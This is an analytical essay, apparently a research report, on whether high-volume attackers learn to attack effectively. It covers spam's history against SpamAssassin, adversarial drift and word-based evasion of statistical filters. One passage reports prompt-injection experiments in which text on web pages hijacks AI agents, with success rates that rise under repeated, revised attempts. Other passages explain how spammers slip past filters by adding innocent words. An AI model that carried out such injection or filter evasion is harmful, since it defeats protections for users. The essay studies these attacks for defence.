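# Do cheap, high-volume attackers learn to attack effectively with AI? Evidence from spam and recent AI misuse

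## What it would mean for mass attackers to learn

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, mostly to advertise goods or defraud recipients. The first known example dates from 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Twenty years later about a tenth of all email was spam, and by the mid-2000s as much as four fifths was, though mail providers blocked most of it before anyone saw it. A spammer is the standard example of a cheap, high-volume attacker, someone who makes a great many attempts at almost no cost each and accepts that nearly all of them will fail.

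Mass attackers can now use AI models to write their messages and code. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, studied the question with 43 specialists in online abuse and concluded that generative AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks, while also strengthening the defence. How much the extra scale matters in the long run depends on whether attackers learn from their many failures. If they do, a flood of clumsy AI-assisted attacks will be followed by more effective ones; otherwise, it is mainly a nuisance and an expense.

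Spam is good evidence on this question. Very many people have tried it, a message costs next to nothing to send, and the archives go back far enough for researchers to date individual tricks in spam from 1998 to 2010. A few computer scientists infiltrated spammers' operations and counted sales. Drawing on that work, Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while American firms and consumers alone bore costs of almost $20 billion. Spam is also a harder test of learning than a fixed target would be, because the defenders changed too. When a filter's operators retrain it every day, spammers may have to improve just to keep the same share of messages getting through.

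### How mail providers stop spam

A spam filter scores each incoming message and, if the score is above some threshold, moves the message to a junk folder or refuses it. Early filters used rules written by hand. Later ones used machine learning to estimate, from examples of spam and legitimate mail, how strongly each word or other feature suggests that a message is one or the other. A lower threshold catches more spam but also causes more false positives, which are legitimate messages treated as spam. Losing a job offer hurts a user far more than seeing one more advertisement for pills, so operators set the threshold high and let some spam through.

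A blocklist filters mail by sender instead of by text. It lists the numeric Internet addresses of machines from which a mail server refuses all mail. Spammers responded by sending as much as they could from one machine before its address reached the lists, then switching to another. Many providers also keep a reputation for each sender, a running score of how often its mail has been spam, and they can do the same for a link or any other feature of a message.

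Spammers and email providers each need a way to find out what worked and change what they do next. Providers get feedback when users click "report spam". A spammer can open an account with the same provider, send test messages to it and see whether they reach the inbox. Sales also give the spammer feedback, which is slower and noisier but closer to what the spammer cares about.

### Change and improvement

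Adaptation is a change of method in response to a defence, whether or not the new method works better. For example, a spammer adapts by starting to misspell "free" because filters penalise the word. Effectiveness is the harm or profit an attacker obtains per attempt, or per unit of cost, against the defences of the time. The definition includes those defences because a message from 2010 might pass every filter of 1998 and still earn less in 2010 than a cruder message earned in 1998.

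Whether mass attackers have learned also depends on cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. In its example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people the attacker tries, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. So a spammer who doubles the success rate by spending an hour on every recipient has switched to targeted attacks rather than become a better mass attacker.

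A breakthrough is a change of method that sharply raises effectiveness and that defenders do not quickly undo. Displacement is when attackers move to another method or target because the old one is no longer worthwhile. Criminologists have argued about both for decades, and *Expect offenders to react*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, has examples that fit these terms. Bicycle thieves found that a cheap ballpoint pen would open a widely used lock, which was a breakthrough for as long as people kept using the lock. By contrast, better technology made safecracking rare, and it has stayed rare. The guide also warns against assuming that crime always moves elsewhere, because researchers do not always find displacement, and when they do, it seldom cancels the whole benefit of prevention.

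The guide's longest example is harder to classify. In the mid-1990s, British police, the Home Office and card issuers cut credit card fraud by lowering the sums above which shops had to seek authorisation and by posting new cards more securely. Losses later rose again through purchases made without presenting a card, which Internet shopping had multiplied, and through counterfeit cards, reportedly the work of organised gangs in East Asia. The guide calls this long-term adaptation and allows that the original offenders or new ones may be responsible. But little of it requires a thief who learned to beat the new checks, because much of the fraud moved to where the checks did not apply and some of it was committed by different people.

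### Four routes from volume to effective attacks

If attacks become more effective after years of mass attempts, at least four different things could explain it, and each has different implications for what defenders should expect next.

An individual attacker may learn by trial and error. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites research reporting that malware authors often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the code until no scanner detects it. This feedback is quick and free, and it arrives before the attack begins.

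Selection can raise the average success rate without anyone learning. Suppose 900 spammers each make one sale per million messages, 100 make ten, and everyone sends a million messages. The average is 1.9 sales per million. If the 900 quit, the average rises to ten, but total sales fall from 1,900 to 1,000. Total sales rise only if newcomers arrive and copy the survivors.

There is good recent evidence that people copy attacks that succeed. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) followed players who attacked one another's AI defences with text, and recorded whether the target of an attack used the same text on someone else within seven days. Targets did so after 10.0% of successful attacks and 0.72% of failed ones. The gap was still 7.3 percentage points after adjusting for factors including the attack's text, its popularity and the target's own history. The rate after near-misses was only 1.0%,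 even though almost all the near-miss replies in a checked sample read as if the attack had worked, so players copied what the game scored as a win. Spammers have no equivalent score. A spammer who receives a rival's message knows that it passed the filter, but not whether anyone bought what it advertised.

Mass attackers can also buy what others have learned. A few innovators develop a method and sell it to everyone else, who need no more skill than before. In the spam business, specialists infected home computers and rented them out, in one case for $3 per machine per month. Ready-made tools still appeal to buyers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that low-skill criminals got little from AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts. Volume matters here because many unskilled buyers pay for the seller's research, and the seller learns from their complaints when a product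 has stopped working.

The remaining possibility is luck. With enough attempts, some will succeed, and the successes may look like skill to anyone who does not see the failures.

### What chance alone can do

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

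1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is one million, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With ten million attempts, at least one success is nearly certain. The attackers haven't learned anything in either case, and the expected yield is still one success per million attempts.

Learning means that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises while the defence stays equally strong. If p doubles from one in a million to two in a million, a million attempts have about an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Two million attempts at the original p have the same chance, so a defender who counts only breaches cannot tell whether attackers have become more skilful or are just making more attempts. To distinguish the two, the defender also has to count failed attempts.

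Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's mass attacks on a given target, such as those by worms or by botnets (networks of hijacked computers), typically all fail or all succeed, because every copy uses the same technique against the same defence. Spam is partly like this. A large provider runs much the same filter for millions of users, so a million identical messages are roughly one attempt on the filter and, if it lets them through, a million attempts on readers. To get more attempts on the filter, a spammer has to vary the message, and AI models can plainly produce variations at low cost.

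Lohn then asks what happens if attempts really are independent and the defender has several layers. If each of k layers fails with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability q^k, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q^k)^n. Ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time leave a risk of about 0.1% from five attempts. Increasing the layers two and a half times, to 25, keeps the risk at or below that level even if attempts grow 200,000-fold, to a million. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which may not hold, because a spammer's trick that hides a word from one text filter may well hide it from the next.

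Extra layers of defense slow attackers who learn much less than attackers who rely on luck. In a second model, Lohn lets an attacker who has broken a layer keep it broken. If each of two layers can be broken in one attempt out of fifty, an attacker who must break both at once by luck needs 2,500 attempts on average, because the odds multiply. An attacker who can break them one at a time needs about 98, because the second layer only adds to the attempts spent on the first.

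The defender in this model is protected because every attempt may also expose the attacker. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers, 15 layers that take 20 attempts each to break, a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, and a defender who repairs all the layers on finding an intruder. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in a hundred million. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model gives equal weight to the defender's feedback loop and the attacker's.

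The formula also estimates how often repeated attempts would succeed by luck alone. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which text on a web page carries instructions meant to hijack an AI agent that reads it. On 1,024 tasks, the original attacks succeeded between 0.49% and 4% of the time, depending on the target. With up to 64 attempts and revisions in between, the range was 31% to 95%. Against GPT-5.5, the first-attempt rate was 0.49%, from which the formula predicts about 27% after 64 independent attempts. The observed rate was 65%, so the revisions helped. Against another target, the predicted and observed rates were both about 93%. Against Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73% but the attackers reached only 31%, probably because the formula treats all tasks as equally easy, when a few may be easy and the rest nearly impossible. A result above the prediction is therefore decent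 evidence that the attacks improved, but they may have improved even if the result is below it. Feedback also doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes initial experiments in which ten attempts with feedback did no better than ten independent ones.

### Adversarial drift

Spam can change for reasons unrelated to filters. Spammers switch from selling pills to selling watches, or a holiday approaches, and a filter trained in June does worse in December. Machine learning researchers call any such change in the data concept drift. Adversarial drift is the part that attackers cause by trying to evade the detector. In the spam example from *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), new campaigns cause natural drift, and spammers add adversarial drift by choosing less obvious synonyms and misspelling words to get past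 the filter.

The standard reference on adversarial drift is *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). According to Baqazi's lecture slides of the same title, their concept covers both changes that evade a classifier immediately and changes that make later evasion easier. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *THUTMOSE* (2016), a BAE Systems report for the US Air Force, it means slowly feeding a detector misleading training data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three features that distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and the change is aimed at making that classifier perform worse.

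For a historian of spam, the most useful sign of learning is that a change in spam depends on the filter. Spammers are probably reacting to the filter if a trick fades soon after one provider starts to detect it but persists at providers that don't. If spam everywhere switches from advertising pills to advertising watches at the same time, the more likely cause is the market for watches.

Adversarial drift is evidence that attackers adapt, but it doesn't establish whether their attacks are effective. A defender can counter most drift by retraining on fresh examples. The exception is "data nullification", a concept Sethi and Kantardzic take from the 2013 paper, in which attackers learn so much about the legitimate data that they imitate it perfectly. Retraining on the same features then can't separate the two, so the defender has to find new features, which takes people and time. A spammer's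 success at this could fairly be called a breakthrough.

### Evidence that would separate the routes

The obvious way to test whether spammers learn is to run one unchanged filter on spam from successive years. If more and more gets through, spammers have moved away from what that filter detects. But the filters they actually faced also changed, so this test measures adaptation without showing whether attacks became more effective. Measuring effectiveness requires data on income, infections or stolen passwords per message sent, against the defences in use at the time. Such data are rare because most of the people who have them are criminals.

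Luck is the easiest explanation to test once the number of attempts is known. If attackers succeed by luck, the success rate per attempt should stay flat as volume grows, and an attacker who did well one month should do no better than others the next. If they succeed because they bought tools, the same trick should appear in mail from many unrelated senders within days, then disappear from all of it when the seller is arrested or a defender breaks the tool. Price lists and customer complaints on criminal forums would also be evidence of bought tools.

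Trial and error is much harder to distinguish from selection, because both gradually raise spammers' average results. If spammers learn by trial and error, their individual results improve, and they send test messages before each change of method. Under selection, each spammer's results stay about the same, but the weak ones drop out and newcomers start with the survivors' methods. Telling the two apart requires following individual spammers over months or years. A mail provider's logs record messages, which are hard to link to individuals because one spammer may send from thousands of addresses and many spammers may rent the same botnet.

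## Spam tricks against SpamAssassin, 1998 to 2010

SpamAssassin is a free, open-source spam filter that many mail servers have run since the early 2000s. Its old versions are still available, so researchers can run the 2002 version on spam from 2009 and count what it misses. Spammers could also download the filter and read its rules to find out what it penalised.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

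SpamAssassin runs several hundred tests on each message. Most look for a pattern in the text or in the headers, the lines above the text that give the sender, the date and the route the message took. One test looks for "Vigara", "Viaggra" and two other misspellings of Viagra. Each test has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the tests a message matches. If the total is above a threshold, usually 5.0, the filter marks the message as spam.

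Suppose, with invented scores, that a misspelt drug name scores 2.5, a subject line in capitals 1.2 and an impossible date 1.6. A message with all three totals 5.3 and goes to the junk folder. If the spammer stops using capitals, the total falls to 4.1 and the message passes. One small change may therefore be enough to evade the filter. But the spammer can't be sure of the result on someone else's server, because users can change any score, according to SpamAssassin's own list of tests, and the filter can also use blocklists, databases of known spam and word probabilities.

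SpamAssassin's developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, adding rules for new tricks and dropping rules that no longer helped. Only 308 of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release remained in the July 2003 release, which added 283 new ones.

### Six releases and 2.2 million messages

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, used these versions to date changes in spam. They ran each of six releases (2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009) on 2.2 million spam messages sent between March 1998 and February 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 with spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam). Guerra and colleagues switched off every rule that needs outside information, such as a blocklist, because nobody could reconstruct what the blocklists had contained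 years earlier.

Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules an average message matched. The count peaked at about the time of the release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent to show a decline. The count fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others. They took the declines to mean that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and then use that tactic less.

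Guerra and colleagues also looked for the "best" release for each message, the one with the most matching rules. Apart from the oldest, releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. They took this as a clear sign that spammers began to drop the old tactics as soon as a new release appeared.

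Many spammers evidently kept using old techniques. In 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release worked best on 60% of spam, the 2007 release on more than 15%, and each of the older ones on about 10%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must be rough or count ties more than once. Guerra and colleagues concluded that several "generations" of spam circulate at any time. Some spammers adopt new techniques early, while others keep using old ones because their mailing software is old or they believe the old techniques still work.

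### Tricks that died out and tricks that spread

The terms for what happens to a trick come from Pu and Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), which used a single release of SpamAssassin. Extinction means that a trick's share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero, co-existence means that it keeps a steady share even though filters detect it, and any other pattern is called complex. Of the 495 tests they followed, 48% showed extinction, 13% co-existence and 39% a complex pattern.

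Guerra and colleagues added the date on which SpamAssassin began to detect each trick, and compared its share of spam before and after. Some of the largest changes were these:

| Trick | Year of the rule | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Message ID with a telltale run of zeroes | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
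| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine's name built from four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Mail software attaches a label called a message ID to every message. Spammers' programs imitated Microsoft Outlook's message IDs to make spam look like ordinary mail, but got the format wrong. Real Outlook mail doesn't contain this error, so filter developers could use it to identify spam. Spammers could correct the error without losing sales, and it almost disappeared.

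Some tricks spread after SpamAssassin started to detect them, and the reasons are less clear. Email standards require software to encode any character outside the basic Latin set, and "illegal" characters are those that a sender has left unencoded. They became a little rarer after the 2003 rule, then more common, and declined again only after 2008. Guerra and colleagues suspect that some outside condition caused this pattern. A rise in spam written in Japanese, Chinese or Russian would make these characters more common even if no one was trying to evade the filter. Home computers often have names built from four numbers, so the growth in those names probably reflects the spread of botnets. A spammer with thousands of hijacked home computers had good reason to keep using them even if one filter added a point or two to the spam score for the name.

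In one of the best-known tricks that later died out, many spammers around 2003 used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to break up suspicious words in ways readers couldn't see. The trick began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released rules against it in 2004. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues considered this confirmed by the SpamAssassin rules. Because of the timing, those rules can't have started the decline, though other filters may have.

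The lists of extinct and co-existing tricks also need some caution. Each of the ten extinct tricks that Guerra and colleagues list had a share of at least 11% before its rule appeared, and each of the ten co-existing tricks had 3% or less. A trick with a 1% share can't fall by ten percentage points, so ranking tricks by the size of the change picks out common tricks that faded and rare ones that spread. Random variation would produce such lists too. Most of the tricks that each release newly detected became rarer afterwards, which is better evidence of a reaction by spammers, though it can also be explained without one.

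Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They classified 51% of tests as extinct, 31% as co-existent and 18% as complex. The two figures for extinction, 48% and 51%, look like a successful replication, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published their criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. If b(n) is a trick's score for month n and M is the last month, their measure of co-existence is

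e = Σ b(n) / (M − n + 1)².

The monthly score b(n) is 10 if the trick appears in 10% to 80% of messages, 5 if it appears in less than 10%, 1 if it appears in more than 80%, and −10 if it is absent, or −1,000 if it is absent in the last month. The weights are 1 for the last month, 1/4 for the month before, 1/9 for the one before that, and so on, so the weighted positive scores can't total more than about 16. A trick missing in the last month therefore can't count as co-existent, and it counts as extinct unless its share has fluctuated a lot.

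This rule counts some tricks as extinct only because the sample is small. Irwin and Friedman had about 3,400 messages a month, so a trick that appeared at a steady rate of one message in 10,000 had about a 71% chance of being absent from the last month and counted as extinct. The rule also counts tests that never matched any message as extinct. Irwin and Friedman say that differences in the data, software and criteria severely limit the comparison. Their replication confirms that many tricks are rare or short-lived, but it provides little evidence about filters.

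### Four kinds of spam

Guerra and colleagues also checked which releases would have caught each message, using only the content rules and the threshold of 5.0. A clustering program sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. The table shows the share of each group that each release detected.

| Share of all messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | When most common |
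|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% | before 2002 |
| 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% | about 2002 to 2004 |
| 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% | from about 2004 |
| 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% | growing from 2007 |

The largest group is what Guerra and colleagues call "classical" spam, which probably mentions Viagra and pills openly. Every release of SpamAssassin, a free filter, caught most of it. It still made up about a fifth of spam in 2010, when the filter had been able to detect these methods for eight years.

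The group with 36% of messages looks most like a success for spammers. It became the main kind of spam around 2004, and the 2005 release detected only 22% of it. So until January 2007, the most common kind of spam mostly got past SpamAssassin's current content rules. The complete filter, with blocklists and learning switched on, may have caught much more of it, and nobody knows how much reached an inbox or sold anything. The 2007 release detected nearly all of it. If this was a breakthrough, defenders undid it after about three years. Even so, this kind of spam still made up almost half of the total in 2010.

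SpamAssassin's developers added rules against a new kind of spam in the first release after it passed about 10% of the volume. They also let old rules lapse after the spam they targeted became less common. The spam that was common before 2002 had dropped below 10% in 2001, and the 2009 release caught almost none of it, though its share had begun to rise slightly by 2010. Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest running old and new filters together, since a filter tuned only to the latest spam can miss older kinds.

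### How fast spam changed

Terry Sullivan argued in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004) that spam changes slowly. His data came from Thomas Juntunen, who had kept all the spam that had arrived since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run it through one version of SpamAssassin. Juntunen (2004) told a mailing list of filter developers that the result showed spam changed much more slowly than people thought. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analysed 2,500 messages with principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined ones. Two combined measurements kept 86% of the information in the SpamAssassin tests. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70%, while the other changed and accounted for 16%.

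Sullivan could only see changes that a SpamAssassin test detected, and would have missed any new trick that no test looked for. This may be why Sullivan found stability, while Guerra and colleagues, who used rules from six different years, found a succession of new techniques. The two results are compatible if spammers kept most of their old habits and added new ones.

Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, concluded, contrary to Sullivan, that the spam business was becoming more sophisticated and "capricious". They followed the Spam Archive until 2013, when it held 5.5 million messages. They used a program to group words into topics, and the topic they labelled business news dominated until 2004. The leading topic then changed eleven times, ending with false notices about the recipient's account, many of which imitated social networks. Spammers also copied long lists of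 recipients less often, possibly because filters had started to count them.

Most of this evidence shows only that spam changed, because the study did not test whether the later messages got past filters more often. Lists of frequent words are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues explain the word "dass" in the spam of June 2008 as the name of a defence system on European fighter aircraft. Nearby words in the list include "kinder", "angst" and "euro", so "dass" is more likely the German word for "that", and the spam was probably an advertisement in German.

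A master's thesis by Bhuthegowda (2018), *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, seems to support Sullivan for the later years. Bhuthegowda trained a separate classifier on the archive's spam from each year and tested it on the other years up to 2016. The classifier from 2000 quickly lost accuracy after 2001, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on every year. However, the legitimate mail was the same for every year and came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A classifier could therefore score well on many years of spam just by distinguishing Enron's mail from other mail. Bhuthegowda recognised this problem. Many of the strongest signs of spam were character encodings, which may only mean that Enron's employees hadn't used them.

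How fast an attack changes also depends on which part of it is measured. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) studied more than 3,500 malicious programs from three families, which are groups of programs that share code. Malware authors usually "pack" a program, compressing or encrypting it so that scanners see only scrambled data, and they can keep producing new variants by changing the key. Singh and colleagues got samples that an antivirus company had already unpacked, and compared the instructions in them. The programs' similarity to an early one stayed about the same over more than five years. Classifiers trained on older samples also did about as well as those trained on newer ones. One type was 99.78% accurate when trained on the older samples and 99.69% when trained on the newer ones. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a large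 difference, and in that one the classifier trained on newer samples did worse.

The sample spans five years but is less varied than that suggests. About 87% of the programs in one family dated from 2008, and 795 of them had the same time stamp to the second, so they were probably copies of one program in different packing. Programs in a family also resemble one another by definition. Singh and colleagues therefore claim negligible drift only for these families. Still, their result makes sense for a cheap, high-volume attacker. Changing the packing is automatic and defeats a scanner that examines only the surface, whereas rewriting the program takes work and gains little until scanners can analyse the program inside the packing. Spammers also chose the easier change when they misspelled a drug's name but kept selling the drug.

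### Whether the rules would have aged anyway

SpamAssassin's developers wrote their rules from spam they had already seen. Such rules match later spam less well even if spammers never react to them. Suppose spammers replace half of their tricks every year for reasons unrelated to filters. Rules written from the spam of 2004 would then cover all of that year's tricks, half of those used in 2003 and 2005, and a quarter of those used in 2006. The number of matches would rise until the developers wrote the rules and fall afterwards, the same pattern that Guerra and colleagues found.

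Spam changes a good deal for reasons unrelated to filters. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a post on an anti-spam blog, describes a flood of messages in September 2004 with the subject "Dan Rather must be fired!", after a scandal about an American television presenter. The blogger predicted that it would end in less than ten days, and it lasted nine. Floods of spam promoting shares also usually ended after about a week. SpamAssassin's developers published a new version every few months, so many campaigns ended before a new version could include a rule against them.

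Showing that spammers reacted would require a decline steeper than the natural one. Guerra and colleagues could have compared the decline with the rise before the release, or with what happened to similar tricks that had no rule, but they did neither. Their most striking result, the fall from 65% to under 30% for release 3.2.0, may also partly or entirely reflect a change in how Guenter collected spam. According to Wang and colleagues, the archive swelled in 2006 because one trap accepted mail to any name at its domain and received enormous numbers of near-identical messages. Guenter later disabled the trap, which Guerra and colleagues do not mention, although they used the same archive. The fall between 2006 and 2007 is therefore not good evidence that spammers reacted within a year.

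The most direct test comes from *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on the blog jmason.ie in which the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason tracked a single rule. The rule recognised an unusual format in the line separating the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate messages. It appeared in the project's public source code in May 2004 and in a release that September. Matches should have fallen in May if spammers watched the source code, or in September if they watched releases. The rule worked about equally well for the four months after May, declined slightly after September, and was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005.

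Mason concluded that most spammers either couldn't or didn't bother to change the structure of their messages in response to SpamAssassin. He suspected that many used pirated mailing programs and couldn't get updates, and that SpamAssassin mattered less to them than the filters of AOL, then a large American Internet provider with plenty of gullible customers. His example is a single rule, which he chose to show that good rules can last, but it is enough to refute the idea that a rule quickly becomes useless once it is published.

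Some experiments used mail that real people received. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006), Cormack and Lynam ran about 49,000 messages sent to one person, in order, through different filters. SpamAssassin with its learning component switched off missed an estimated 7.7% of spam at the beginning and 11.4% at the end. Most of the filters that kept learning missed less by the end. An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), found that the filter's effectiveness had barely changed over two years in which both it and spam had evolved. So fixed rules caught a smaller share of spam over time, and regular updates were roughly enough to keep up. Neither study can show whether spammers were avoiding the rules or changing their messages for other reasons.

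Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, came closer to separating the causes. They trained a filter on one month of a person's mail and tested it on a later month. They measured error as the chance that the filter ranked a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. For one recipient, the error was 0.02% when the training mail was from the month before, and between 0.1% and 0.2% when the training mail was six or seven months old. They then removed dates and other clues to a message's age, and trained the filter on old mail of one kind and recent mail of the other. Old spam with recent legitimate mail worked nearly as well as recent mail of both kinds. Recent spam with old legitimate mail did worse, even though the senders of legitimate mail were not trying to evade anything.

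The other recipient's mail showed no clear difference of this kind, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack warn against generalising. Ageing legitimate mail also cannot explain the curves of Guerra and colleagues, who counted matches only in spam. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's experiment still shows that a filter can get worse without an adversary. It also suggests that spammers changed their mail less over several months of evasion than one would expect in an arms race.

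### Traps and turnover

Spam traps record what spammers send, but not whether a message would have reached an inbox at Hotmail or AOL or led to a sale. The archive therefore can't show whether spam became more effective, even if it looks more sophisticated. It may also overrepresent careless spammers, because anyone who learned to recognise trap addresses and removed them from their mailing list would disappear from the archive, and the most capable spammers are the most likely to have done this.

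The archive doesn't identify senders either, so turnover among spammers can look like learning. Large senders sometimes disappeared together. In November 2008, McColo, a company that hosted spammers' servers, lost its Internet connection, and the daily count of spam dropped abruptly in one of the mailboxes that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied. If those spammers used one set of mailing programs and their successors used another, a whole group of tricks would have disappeared without anyone learning a better one.

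In 2010, most spam belonged to kinds that SpamAssassin had been able to detect for at least three years. None of these objections undermines that finding. Spam traps record what spammers sent, and ageing rules can't explain the persistence of old spam, since these rules kept matching. Either the senders didn't know that SpamAssassin could detect their mail, or enough of it was still reaching people with weaker filters. In both cases, a defender with a good filter benefits because it can already detect much of the spam that arrives.

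The disappearance of certain technical errors is the best evidence of adaptation in the archive, though it is not conclusive. Fashion and demand affect which products spammers advertise, but they don't explain why spam stops containing badly forged Outlook message IDs. When such an error falls from 23% of spam to 1%, somebody has probably corrected it or replaced the program that made it, and the most obvious reason is that filters had started to look for it. The person who fixed it may not have been a spammer. If Mason is right that many spammers depended on mailing programs they could not modify, a single programmer may have corrected the format for hundreds of them, while spammers with pirated copies kept sending the error until they found a newer copy.

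## Evading and poisoning statistical spam filters

SpamAssassin's developers had to notice a spammer's trick before they could write a rule against it. A statistical filter learns from examples, so its operators can keep it current by training it on new mail. *A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), popularised this method with a simple filter that missed fewer than five in every 1,000 spam messages and blocked none of Graham's legitimate mail. Graham told the computing association USENIX that the idea was older and that this version just worked well and was easy to implement.

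Graham compared most earlier defences to pesticides that only breed resistant insects, and hoped that a filter that kept learning would do better. Over the next few years, researchers found several ways to beat such filters in experiments, but the strongest attacks needed information that real spammers may not have had.

### How the filter combines words

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the filter compares how often it occurs in the two collections and estimates the probability p that a message containing it is spam. It counts legitimate uses double, to reduce false positives, and keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

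P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)].

If P is above 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. The formula assumes that words occur independently, which is false, but it works well enough in practice.

One spam message in Graham's essay contained "enter", "quality" and "investment", which had spam probabilities of 0.908, 0.892 and 0.857. If only these words counted, the message would score 0.998. The arithmetic is easier with odds, p / (1 − p), because the filter can multiply them. The three words have odds of about 9.8, 8.3 and 6.0, and their product before rounding is about 486 to 1. "Shortest" and "mandatory" were both rare in Graham's spam, with probabilities of 0.047, so each divides the odds by about 20.

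| Words counted | Odds of spam | Score |
|---|---|---|
| enter, quality, investment | 486 to 1 | 0.998 |
| the same, plus "shortest" | 24 to 1 | 0.960 |
| the same, plus "mandatory" | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 |
| the same, plus "standardization" (0.073) | 1 to 11 | 0.09 |

Two innocent words are enough to get this message through. A neutral word, with a probability of 0.5, has odds of one and doesn't change the result. The spammer therefore needs words that are much more common in the recipient's legitimate mail than in spam, such as friends' names and terms from the recipient's work. Graham argued that spammers couldn't know what these words were. "Lisp", a programming language, appeared often in Graham's legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it worked almost like a password. One advertisement got through because it happened to mention three other programming languages and a friend's name.

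This argument assumes that each person has a filter trained on their own mail. If millions of people share one filter, a spammer only has to find the innocent words once.

### Adding innocent words

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied a spammer who knows the filter's probability for every word, and so doesn't need to send test messages, and a filter operator who doesn't expect an attack. They modeled this as a game in which the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words to a message is worthwhile. They used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace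 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

The operator then responds with a new filter. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as exactly that message, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for spam. It missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. But the operator also has perfect information, including what each change costs the spammer.

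Dalvi and colleagues also simulated, with some simplifications, a repeated game in which the spammer and the filter took turns adapting to each other, and it never reached a stable state. Words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. They then became signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer used them again. The filter's results alternated between two levels, so the spammer kept adapting without becoming more effective in the long run.

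In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the spammer much less information. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, like Graham's. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the word weights jointly to best separate spam from legitimate mail.

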